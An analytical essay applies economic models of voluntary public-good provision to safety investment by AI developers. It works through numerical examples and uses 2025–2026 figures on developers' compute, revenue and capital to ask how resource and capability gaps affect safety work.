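# Inequality and public-good models applied to gaps among AI developers

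## The models, the developers and the two kinds of gap

In economics, a public good is something that nobody can exclude others from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. National defence is the textbook example. In a smaller example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob can pay for a streetlight outside his house, but he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Because everyone benefits no matter who pays, it is not obvious who will pay or how much. Economists have built a family of models to answer that question for parties who differ in wealth and whom nobody can force to contribute.

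Developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that train advanced general-purpose AI models, face a version of the same problem. Work that makes a serious AI accident less likely also protects people who paid nothing for it, including rival developers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little of this work, because a company bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and each company can wait for the others to invest. Developers also differ in how much they can spend and how good their models are. Applying the economists' models to them means asking how safety work changes when those differences grow or shrink. The answer depends largely on which difference changes and on how the companies' separate efforts combine into a level of safety for everybody.

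The analogy holds only if developers care at least somewhat about safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe responsible development as a collective action problem, provided that companies would themselves prefer risks closer to the socially best level, and they believe many would. In the basic model, a developer that placed no value on the common level of safety would contribute nothing, however rich it was.

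### The voluntary provision game

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, gave the theory its standard form. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, call it the canonical model and break it into four parts:

- Each party has an endowment *w*, the resources it holds before it decides anything. It splits them between private use *x* and a contribution *g* to the public good, so that x + g = w, and neither amount can be negative.
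- The level of the public good, *G*, is the sum of everyone's contributions.
- Each party cares about two things, its own *x* and the common *G*. It does not mind who paid for *G*.
- All parties choose at once, and each takes the others' contributions as given. There is no bargaining and no contract.

For a household, *x* is food and rent. For a developer, *w* would be computing power, money and skilled staff, though how to measure these is a separate question. *x* would be whatever the developer uses them for apart from safety, such as bigger training runs, new products and sales. The analogy is imperfect because one developer's bigger training run may push its rivals to hurry, while a household's spending on food does not harm its neighbours. The game has no term for this effect on rivals.

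The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea. In practice, one finds an equilibrium by working out each party's best response, which is the contribution that suits it best given what the others contribute. The parties are in equilibrium when each one's contribution is a best response to the others'.

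Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium if both goods are "normal", meaning that a richer party would want more of each. Cornes and Hartley explain why by considering what each party would contribute in an equilibrium with a given total *G*. Each would give less if the total were higher, so the sum of their contributions falls as *G* rises and can equal *G* at only one value. Uniqueness helps with prediction, because a model with many equilibria doesn't determine which one the parties will reach.

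Economists have since applied the game beyond charity and households. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, list applications to military alliances, global environmental problems and open-source software. But the literature they review deals mostly with how *G* changes when wealth moves from one party to another.

### Why the total falls short

A contributor in this game gives until one more unit of the public good, *G*, is worth exactly one unit of private use to it. The contributor does not count the benefit that the extra unit brings to everyone else. Suppose three parties are all contributing at an equilibrium. Each would give up one unit of private use for one more unit of *G*, so together they would give up three units for something that takes only one to provide. All three would be better off if each gave a little more, but none would gain by giving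 more alone.

A public good is at its efficient level when the parties' valuations of one more unit add up to the cost of that unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an extreme example of a shortfall. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150, so it is worth building. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob therefore does better by not paying, both when Sally pays (100 against 25) and when she doesn't (nothing against a loss of 50). The same is true for Sally, so the station isn't built. In the voluntary provision game, parties can give any amount rather than all or nothing, and they usually provide some of the public good but too little. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) proves geometrically that when two parties both contribute at the equilibrium, there is another division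 of the same resources that both would prefer.

The "efficient" level here is based only on what safety is worth to the parties in the game, in this case the developers. Askell and colleagues point out that safety failures can also injure people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian, and that companies can be expected to underinvest in preventing such harm. So a group of developers could reach the model's efficient level and still fall well short of what the public would want.

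Inequality of wealth matters in the voluntary provision game only because the game assumes that giving up a unit of private use is harder for a party that has little left. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* studies a similar problem, the reliability of computer systems that many people maintain, but leaves endowments out. Each party gains a fixed value if the system works and bears a constant cost for each unit of effort. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the rest do nothing. Wealth doesn't affect who contributes, because a unit of effort is the same burden to rich and poor. The voluntary provision game's assumption looks right for a small developer that has to take scarce computing power away from training its next model, but weaker for cheap precautions that no company would notice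 in its accounts.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Contributions need not add up. In an article of 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules by which individual efforts might turn into a common level of a public good, and the names he used have stuck:

- Summation: *G* is the total of all contributions.
- Weakest-link: *G* equals the smallest contribution.
- Best-shot: *G* equals the largest contribution.

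Varian explains the difference with city walls. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers come over the wall at its lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

Hirshleifer's example for the minimum was a flood wall, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everybody has only the protection that the least diligent builder provides, and anyone who builds higher wastes the extra earth.

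The rule changes how much a sensible party contributes. Under summation, other people's contributions substitute for one's own, so a party tends to give less when others give more. With a weakest link, giving more than the lowest contributor achieves nothing and giving less reduces the good for everyone, so parties tend to match each other up to the level each would want for itself. Under best-shot, any contribution below the highest is useless, so most parties have reason to give nothing.

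Brooks does not think the island supports the theory. An islander can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the inland side. On a square island split equally between two owners, that means walling three side-lengths instead of two. This costs more, but he stays dry whatever his neighbour does, so the lowest dyke no longer determines everyone's protection. The objection is a good one and also applies to AI. The claim that safety is only as good as the least careful developer holds where other developers and the public cannot protect themselves from that developer's failures, and one has to check this case by case.

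Many real goods probably lie somewhere between the pure rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the earlier article, describes the cases between summation and weakest-link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If every weight is one, the result is the sum; if the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have zero, it is the minimum. With contributions of 2, 3 and 5, summation gives 10, the minimum is 2 and the maximum is 5. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ would give 4.75, which describes a good for which the laggard's effort matters most but everyone else's still counts.

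### What developers contribute

"Safety work" covers activities that have rather little in common. Five kinds are enough for most purposes:

- Published research: findings and methods for making AI systems safer, released for anyone to use.
- Testing and product safeguards: checks on a model before and after release, and the limits and filters that its developer builds into the product.
- Security and containment: measures that stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, and that keep the model inside the systems where its developer means it to run.
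- Incident reporting: telling other developers, the authorities or the public what went wrong.
- Restraint: developing or deploying more slowly than a developer could, in order to lower risk.

Most of these appear in Askell and colleagues' account of responsible development, which includes testing during development, research on safety and security, and a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project. They also describe the different burdens these measures place on a developer. Testing and research use staff and computing power. A safeguard may make the product worse, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. Restraint may use no resources, but the developer loses revenue or an early position in the market. Treating all of this as a single quantity *g*, subtracted from a single endowment *w*, is a simplification that fits research and testing better than delay.

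The distinction between *g* and *x* is also less clear than the game requires. Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures advance a model's capabilities, and that others need advanced capabilities to carry out. A developer that funds such work contributes to the public good and invests in its own product with the same money.

### Resources and capability

The resource gap is the difference between developers in computing power, money or talent. The capability gap is the difference in what their best models can do, and people often state it in months. A developer is six months behind if its best model today matches the leader's best model from six months ago. The two gaps are easy to confuse, but they can diverge for years, even though more resources probably lead to better models over a long enough period.

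Imitation is one reason the gap in spending between developers may not match the gap in capability. Askell and colleagues list the advantages of coming second in a market, among them free-riding on the front-runner's research and development, better information about what customers want, and more certainty about regulation. A leader could therefore double its spending and still see its lead in capability shrink, because its rivals copy in months what it took years to find. Conversely, a developer that keeps a discovery private or patents it can pull ahead of a rival with an identical budget. The evidence for these mechanisms comes from studies of other industries, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a first-mover advantage in AI may turn out to be weak or absent.

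Capability gaps also depend on how developers use their resources. Two companies of equal size will diverge in capability if one uses its computing power to serve customers and the other uses it for training. The clearest case is a developer that chooses to pause, which falls behind in capability even though it keeps all its chips and staff. Capability gaps can also lead to resource gaps later, because a company that is ahead may get first access to scarce hardware, data and researchers.

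Stating the gap in months can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. If progress speeds up, that difference grows even if the six-month lag and each developer's share of resources don't change.

The distinction between the resource gap and the capability gap matters because the voluntary provision game includes developers' endowments but not who is ahead in capability. Its results about inequality therefore concern only the resource gap. Applying them to the capability gap requires a further argument, and some questions, such as whether a developer would use a lead to slow down, require a different kind of model. The terms "leader" and "laggard" also depend on which gap is meant, since the richest developer may well be the laggard in capability.

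### Three imaginary developers

In a numerical example for comparing predictions, developers A, B and C hold 100 units of resources between them, in one of two distributions.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 36 | 33 | 31 | 100 |
| Wide gap | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

The numbers are an illustration and describe no real company. They also concern resources only; nothing in the table says whose models are better.

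All three developers have the same preferences, represented by 0.75 ln *x* + 0.25 ln *G*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further unit of *x* or *G* is therefore worth less than the one before. With these weights, a developer would put a quarter of its endowment into safety and keep the rest if no one else contributed. Ley uses the same preferences, in an equivalent form without logarithms, for one of his two-party diagrams. The weights keep the arithmetic simple, and there is no evidence that real developers care about safety to this degree. Because all three developers have the same weights, any difference in their behaviour comes from their resources.

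When contributions add up, efficiency requires that the three developers' valuations of one more unit of *G* sum to the one unit of private use given up to provide it. A developer with private use *x* values that unit at x/(3G), so total private use must be three times *G*. With 100 units in total, the efficient level of *G* is 25 in both the narrow gap and the wide gap.

What a developer chooses on its own is another matter. Write *S* for the total that the other two contribute. The developer does best where the last unit is worth the same in either use, that is, where 0.75/x = 0.25/G, or x = 3G. Since x = w − g and G = g + S, this becomes w − g = 3(g + S), and solving for *g* gives the best response:

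g = 0.25w − 0.75S, and never less than zero.

Suppose A holds 36 units, as in the narrow gap, and expects the others to contribute 8 between them. Its best response is 0.25 × 36 − 0.75 × 8 = 9 − 6 = 3. It keeps 33 units and the public good is 11, so the ratio is indeed three to one. Contributing 3 yields a utility of 3.2219, compared with 3.2204 for contributing 2 and 3.2205 for contributing 4.

If the others had contributed nothing, A would have contributed 9 units. Because they contributed 8, A contributed 6 fewer, so the public good rose from 9 to 11 rather than to 17. As long as a developer is still contributing, each unit from the others reduces its own contribution by three quarters of a unit.

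The floor at zero applies when the others contribute a lot. If they gave 16 units, the formula would give A a contribution of minus 3, but A cannot take safety work back out of the common stock, so it contributes nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* lecture notes express this as an inequality. For a party that gives nothing, the last unit of private use is worth at least as much as a further unit of the public good, and the two values must be equal only for those who contribute. In the example, a developer stops contributing when the others' total reaches a third of its own endowment. This threshold is 12 units for A with an endowment of 36, and 3⅓ units for C in the wide gap, where its endowment is 10.

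## What counts as a developer's wealth

In the best-response formula, a developer's endowment, *w*, is a single number such as 36 or 10. For a household, that number is its income. A developer has several kinds of resources that might count as its endowment, and the company with the most of one may rank third or fourth in another. None of these resources behaves quite like the endowment in the models.

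### What an endowment has to be

An endowment in the voluntary provision game has four properties:

- Divisible: a party can shift any amount of it between private use and the public good.
- Transferable: resources can pass from one party to another, unit for unit.
- Comparable: a unit in one party's hands buys as much of the public good as a unit in another's.
- Predetermined: nothing a party does during the game changes how much it had to start with.

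The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes use notation in which each household's income is set outside the model and the public good has a price of one for everybody.

Some results need only some of these properties. The game has an equilibrium even when players cannot transfer resources to each other. The theory's best-known result, however, is about redistribution, so it does involve transfers. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that moving a little wealth from one contributor to another leaves *G* unchanged, whereas a larger move changes who contributes and therefore changes *G*. If developers cannot transfer a resource, researchers can still use the game to compare a narrow gap with a wide one, but no company or government could carry out the redistribution.

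The redistribution result can fail when developers get different amounts of safety from the same spending. Suppose developer A gets two units of safety from each unit it spends, perhaps because it has better models to study, while B gets only one. Now move a unit of endowment from B to A and keep both developers' private spending the same. B contributes one unit less and A one unit more, so *G* rises by one instead of staying the same. Outsiders don't know these rates, and rivals probably don't either. Barbieri and Malueg rework the 1986 model for contributors with private information. They find that crowding-out, the fall in giving when somebody else gives, can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

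### Compute

Computing power, or compute, is a good candidate for the endowment. A developer can use the same chips to train its next model or to test its current one for dangerous behaviour, and can split their time between the two in almost any proportion.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

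Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five American developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.62 million. The ranges around these medians are wide. Google DeepMind's figure could be from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI. The estimates leave out the leading Chinese developers.

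The compute a developer uses seems a better measure of its wealth in this game than the compute it owns, because it can put rented chips to safety work as easily as its own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, so they would look poor if measured by ownership. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips but let their AI laboratories use only part of them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Ownership matters more for how secure the endowment is, since a cloud company may decline to renew a developer's lease.

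Rival developers supply compute to one another, but usually for payment. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and up to $120.5 billion on compute from SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). In such a lease, Anthropic pays for the use of chips, and neither side becomes much richer or poorer at the other's expense, so the lease is not a transfer in the model's sense. A government that gave free computing time to a small developer would be making a transfer.

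Whether compute is predetermined depends on the period, because a developer's fleet hardly changes in a month but is mostly new after two years. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. SpaceX's grew from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in the year to September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Developers cannot always get new capacity sooner by spending more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

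### Revenue and capital

Money is easier to divide and transfer than compute, but developers' accounts are hard to compare. The firmest figures come from Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). American rules require an auditor to check the yearly accounts in a prospectus but not the half-year ones. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) cites an updated filing with revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, which implies about $17 billion for the third quarter.

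Figures for OpenAI are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for its third-quarter figure, and OpenAI declined to comment. Run rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year, are even less reliable. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI told investors that it ended September at roughly $50 billion a year, while another report put the figure at $70 billion. Quarterly revenue of $10 billion comes to $40 billion a year, so the lower figure is easier to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently, so the apparent $7 billion gap between them in the third quarter is approximate.

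Revenue also doesn't reflect what a company spends to earn it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion for OpenAI and $567 million for Anthropic. By those figures, OpenAI's revenue covered only about half of its costs.

Net profit would be a worse guide. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which makes it look poor. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into its shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

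Capital already raised fits the game better, because the developer has it before deciding how to spend it. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its share sale in November was due to bring in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

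Anthropic has already committed much of this money by contract. Daily Sabah reports more than $500 billion of commitments to six partners over a decade, many of them payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. These contracts require Anthropic to spend money on compute but don't specify how it uses that compute. They therefore restrict how Anthropic divides its resources between capability and safety less than their size suggests.

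Google and Meta can draw on far larger businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $127.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. But the largest technology companies now invest almost all the cash their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, compared with $498 billion of cash from operations, according to calculations in the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Meta was also planning to raise up to $95 billion from investors, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

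A parent company's spending is a poor measure of its laboratory's endowment. Google rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other internal purposes, so Google DeepMind receives only part of it.

### Researchers, data, methods and reputation

Skilled researchers may be the scarcest resource, and they fit the public-good model badly. A developer can move an engineer from training to safety, but someone who excels at speeding up training may be ordinary at finding flaws in an AI model, so the exchange is not one for one. Researchers also can't be transferred like cash, because a rival has to persuade them to join.

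Headcounts are available but crude. Nolan gives Anthropic 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and Ynet gives Google about 204,800, most of whom presumably have little to do with its most advanced models. Compute spending per employee gives a better sense of how staff and compute relate. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1.7 million for each of those 5,300 employees. Researchers can do little work on advanced models without compute, so it would be a mistake to add staff and compute together as if they were interchangeable.

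Talent is not quite fixed in advance either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk that employees who joined for the safety mission might leave if they came to feel the company was not living up to it. If cuts to safety work made them leave, the cuts would reduce the company's endowment, which cannot happen in the game.

Data and research methods do not fit the rule that x + g = w, because a developer can use one dataset both to train a model and to test it, and can give a rival a copy while keeping the original. It makes more sense to treat them as raising the yield of compute than as a stock to divide. A developer cannot split or transfer its reputation, which changes with its conduct. Lead time is closer to a stock, since a developer can use it up by slowing down, but it is part of the capability gap.

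Compute in use is probably the best measure of a developer's wealth for questions about the next few months, when its supply of chips is roughly fixed. For questions about the next year or two, I would use capital on hand, since the developer has time to turn it into compute or staff.

### How unequal the developers are

How wealthy SpaceX appears depends heavily on the measure. It ranked last of the five in compute use at the end of 2025, but Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the *Financial Times*, puts its planned investment at $88.1 billion for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027. Its AI business earned $7.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes to computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, its own Grok models and reported deals with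 Anthropic and Google. SpaceX has expanded its data centres quickly but, as Epoch AI notes, now rents some of the capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. During a lease, the chips should count towards the tenant's endowment and the rent towards SpaceX's, because counting the chips for both would overstate the industry's total resources.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Spending in 2026 |
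|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | $10 billion (unconfirmed) | about $50 billion on compute (commitment) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | no separate figure | $195–205 billion (all of Google, planned) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | about $17 billion | $8.9 billion on compute (first half only) |
| Meta | 1.00 million | no separate figure | $135–145 billion (whole company, planned) |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | $7.6 billion | $88.1 billion (whole company, planned) |

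The compute column and OpenAI's commitment come from Epoch AI, and Google's and Meta's plans come from Fitzgerald. OpenAI leads on compute, Anthropic on revenue and Google on spending. The last column mixes different kinds of spending, so it allows only a rough ranking.

Two simple statistics describe how unequal a group is. One is the share the richest member holds. The other is the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everybody holds the same amount and approaches one when a single member of a large group holds everything. It equals the sum of the differences between every pair of members, divided by the product of the number of members and the group's total.

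OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have figures for both compute and AI revenue. Across the three, the Gini coefficient is 0.21 for compute and 0.18 for revenue. Each coefficient is the sum of the differences between pairs of developers, divided by three times the total. For compute, in thousands of H100-equivalents, the differences are 553, 1,128 and 575 and the total is 3,548, which gives 2,256 / (3 × 3,548). For revenue, the differences are $7 billion, $9.4 billion and $2.4 billion and the total is $34.6 billion, which gives 18.8 / (3 × 34.6).

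| | Largest share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, December 2025 | 49% (OpenAI) | 0.21 |
| AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 49% (Anthropic) | 0.18 |
| Imaginary developers, narrow gap | 36% | 0.03 |
| Imaginary developers, wide gap | 60% | 0.33 |

By either measure, the gap among the three companies falls between the narrow and wide gaps of the imaginary developers. The two measures give almost the same degree of inequality but a different richest company, which matters for predicting who will pay for safety. The two sets of figures are nine months apart, though, so some of the difference may reflect what happened in between.

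Across all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, the largest share of compute is 28% and the coefficient is 0.19. Choosing values within the 90% intervals to make the five as alike as possible lowers the coefficient to about 0.08, and choosing them to make the five as unequal as possible raises it to 0.33. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is wide enough that a small change in the coefficient from one year to the next would mean very little.

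### How developers divide what they have

Developers do not usually publish the share of compute or staff that goes to safety. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and running its products. The R&D half includes safety research along with the training of new models, and some product safeguards are counted in the other half.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed share. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and pledged the team 20% of the compute OpenAI had already secured, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

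Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, the promise would have lost value as OpenAI's fleet grew. It covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, which is a fixed amount rather than a share of future compute. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the earlier fleet is about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the later one. The percentage would be higher if "secured" included compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

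More recent statements are less specific. After Anthropic's share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would need to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe and secure, "even more so than it has already". The Hindustan Times report of his remarks gives no percentage. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, and a company may describe its priorities differently to investors. The weight of one quarter that the imaginary developers give to safety therefore remains an assumption.

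### Wealth that grows from deployment

Unlike a household's income, which arrives whether or not the household gives to charity, a developer's wealth depends on what it does with the resources it keeps. Deployment brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, and yields data about how people use the product. Better models can then help with research on the next ones. Mowshowitz reads this last step, "closing the loop", as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, a developer's endowment is both the starting point of the game and partly a result of it.

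Some growth does no harm to the model. Suppose every unit that a developer keeps turns into 1 + r units, so that its final private use is (1 + r)(w − g). With the preferences of the imaginary developers, utility becomes:

0.75 ln(1 + r) + 0.75 ln(w − g) + 0.25 ln *G*

The growth rate appears only in the first term, which the developer cannot influence, so its best response stays the same. Developer A, with 36 units and others contributing 8, still contributes 3. If r is one half, the 33 units it keeps grow to 49.5, so safety becomes a smaller share of the total. With other preferences the contribution may change, because growth increases the private use a developer gives up for each unit it contributes to safety. As long as the rate is constant and both goods remain normal, there is still exactly one equilibrium, and small redistributions of the starting endowments among contributors still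 leave *G* unchanged.

The size of contributions does change if returns depend on scale. Let final private use be proportional to x raised to a power *a*. When *a* is above one, a developer that keeps twice as much ends up with more than twice as much. The developer now does best where x = 3aG, and its best response becomes:

g = (w − 3aS) / (1 + 3a), and never less than zero.

| Returns to what A keeps | A's contribution if others give nothing | A's contribution if others give 8 |
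|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (*a* = ½) | 14.4 | 9.6 |
| Proportional (*a* = 1) | 9 | 3 |
| Increasing (*a* = 2) | 5.1 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. AI-assisted research is a reason to expect increasing returns, while late chip deliveries and a limited number of customers suggest diminishing returns. The difference between the rows is large enough to determine whether A contributes at all.

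Growth over several years is harder to fit into the game. Suppose two developers start with 36 units each, and the resources they retain grow by half every year. One gives a quarter of its endowment to safety each year and gets no private return from it, while the other gives nothing. After three years the first has about 51 units and the second about 122. Their different contributions cause the entire gap, whereas in the game the gap is given and contributions follow from it. A developer that looked ahead would also take the lost growth into account, and would probably give less to safety.

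Rivals' revenues are also linked. OpenAI's revenue growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026, helped by aggressive price cuts, while Anthropic's slowed. If one company's deployment takes customers from another, each company's endowment depends on the other's choices, and the redistribution result no longer follows. Large buyers can also affect chip prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result depends on contributors ignoring how their contributions change the relative prices of private goods, and that it can fail even when all contributors are identical.

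Over about a year, treating the endowment as predetermined is a fair approximation, at least for Anthropic. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, about 3% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. Investors supplied most of the rest, though they did so because they expected later revenue. The prediction that developers will do too little safety work does not depend on this approximation, since a developer that ignores the benefit to others will contribute too little whether its wealth is fixed or growing. The claim that redistribution makes no difference is much less robust. It is safest for small shifts in wealth among developers that already contribute, over a period too short for their choices to alter one another's wealth.

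## Published safety research as a pure public good

The result that redistribution makes no difference applies to pure public goods, meaning those that bring no extra benefit to whoever pays for them. Published safety research fits this description better than most of what developers do for safety, though some kinds fit it better than others.

### Who can use it and who gains

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A developer can exclude others from a finding by keeping it secret, but once the finding is published, a hundred laboratories can apply the method as easily as one. In the model, contributing therefore means publishing the research as well as doing it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that compute, funding and specialists are scarce and easy to withhold, while the knowledge they produce usually spreads. Intellectual property can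 delay this, but researchers in the field tend to post their papers openly.

However, a small developer may be able to read a safety paper for free and still be unable to do much with it. A few institutions hold most of the expertise needed to apply safety research.

Open evaluation tools are programs that anyone can run to test a model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. They cost nothing to copy, but somebody has to keep revising them as models change. They can also become less useful, because a test reveals little about a model trained on the test questions. One developer's careless use can then spoil a tool for other developers, which makes it a less pure public good than a theorem.

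It is harder to settle whether the contributor gains anything extra. Blomquist and colleagues list work that a developer can separate fairly cleanly from improving its product, including testing protocols, tools that detect harmful content, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work, such as making a model more reliable, also improves the product, which makes it an impure public good. Such work may also help others build more powerful systems, so Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing some results only through trusted intermediaries or without the sensitive details. Research shared this way is a club good, which members can all use at once but outsiders cannot use.

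Developers also learn from each other's products. When a company releases a new kind of system and it goes badly wrong, its rivals find out, and the company can do little to stop them. The lesson is a public good, but the company deployed the system to earn revenue and gain a place in the market, and the public bore part of the risk.

### When contributions add up

Published research is a summation good if every paper adds something to a common stock of knowledge. In the running example, a developer that contributes keeps *x* = 3*G* for private use, so when all three contribute, they keep 9*G* in total. Private use and the public good together use up the 100 units, so 10*G* = 100 and *G* = 10. In the narrow-gap case, each developer keeps 30 units, and A, B and C contribute 6, 3 and 1. If each had started with 33⅓ units, each would have contributed 3⅓, and the total would still have been 10.

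This solution is impossible in the wide gap, because C has only 10 units and cannot keep 30. If A contributes alone, it gives 15 units, a quarter of its 60, and keeps 45. B would contribute only if the others gave less than 10 units, a third of B's endowment, and C only if they gave less than 3⅓, a third of C's. A's 15 units exceed both thresholds, so B and C give nothing.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
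|---|---|---|
| Contributions of A, B and C | 6, 3 and 1 | 15, 0 and 0 |
| Private use of A, B and C | 30, 30 and 30 | 45, 30 and 10 |
| Level of the public good | 10 | 15 |
| Efficient level | 25 | 25 |

In this illustration, widening the gap raises total safety research by half, from 10 units to 15, but the total remains well below the efficient level. B is better off even though it starts with 3 fewer units, because it keeps 30 units for private use either way and benefits from the additional safety research. C ends up much worse off, with a third of its former private use.

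When A is the only contributor, total contributions equal a quarter of A's endowment. They approach the efficient level of 25 only as A's share of all resources approaches 100%. At that point the others have almost nothing left for private use, so this is a poor argument for concentrating the industry.

The Gini coefficient does not determine the total either. If B and C had 20 units each instead of 30 and 10, the coefficient would fall from 0.33 to 0.27, but A would still give 15 and the others nothing. For a summation good, the gap between the leader and the other developers matters more than the gaps among developers that give nothing.

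### Why small transfers change nothing

If 2 units move from A to C in the narrow-gap case, the developers hold 34, 33 and 33. They contribute 4, 3 and 3, and the total is still 10. A contributes 2 units less, C contributes 2 more, and each still keeps 30.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that the level of a public good does not depend on how income is divided among the developers who contribute to it, even if their preferences differ. At given prices, the amount each contributor wants to spend privately depends only on the level of the public good. These amounts plus the cost of the public good must equal the contributors' combined income. Since that equation contains only total income, dividing the total differently does not change the level that solves it.

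The proof assumes that everyone involved in the transfer already contributes and that nobody loses more than they were giving. It also assumes that people privately provide only one public good. Warr notes that the argument does not carry over directly when everyone contributes to two or more. Developers may contribute to published research, open tools and incident reports at once, so the result is less secure for them than the example suggests.

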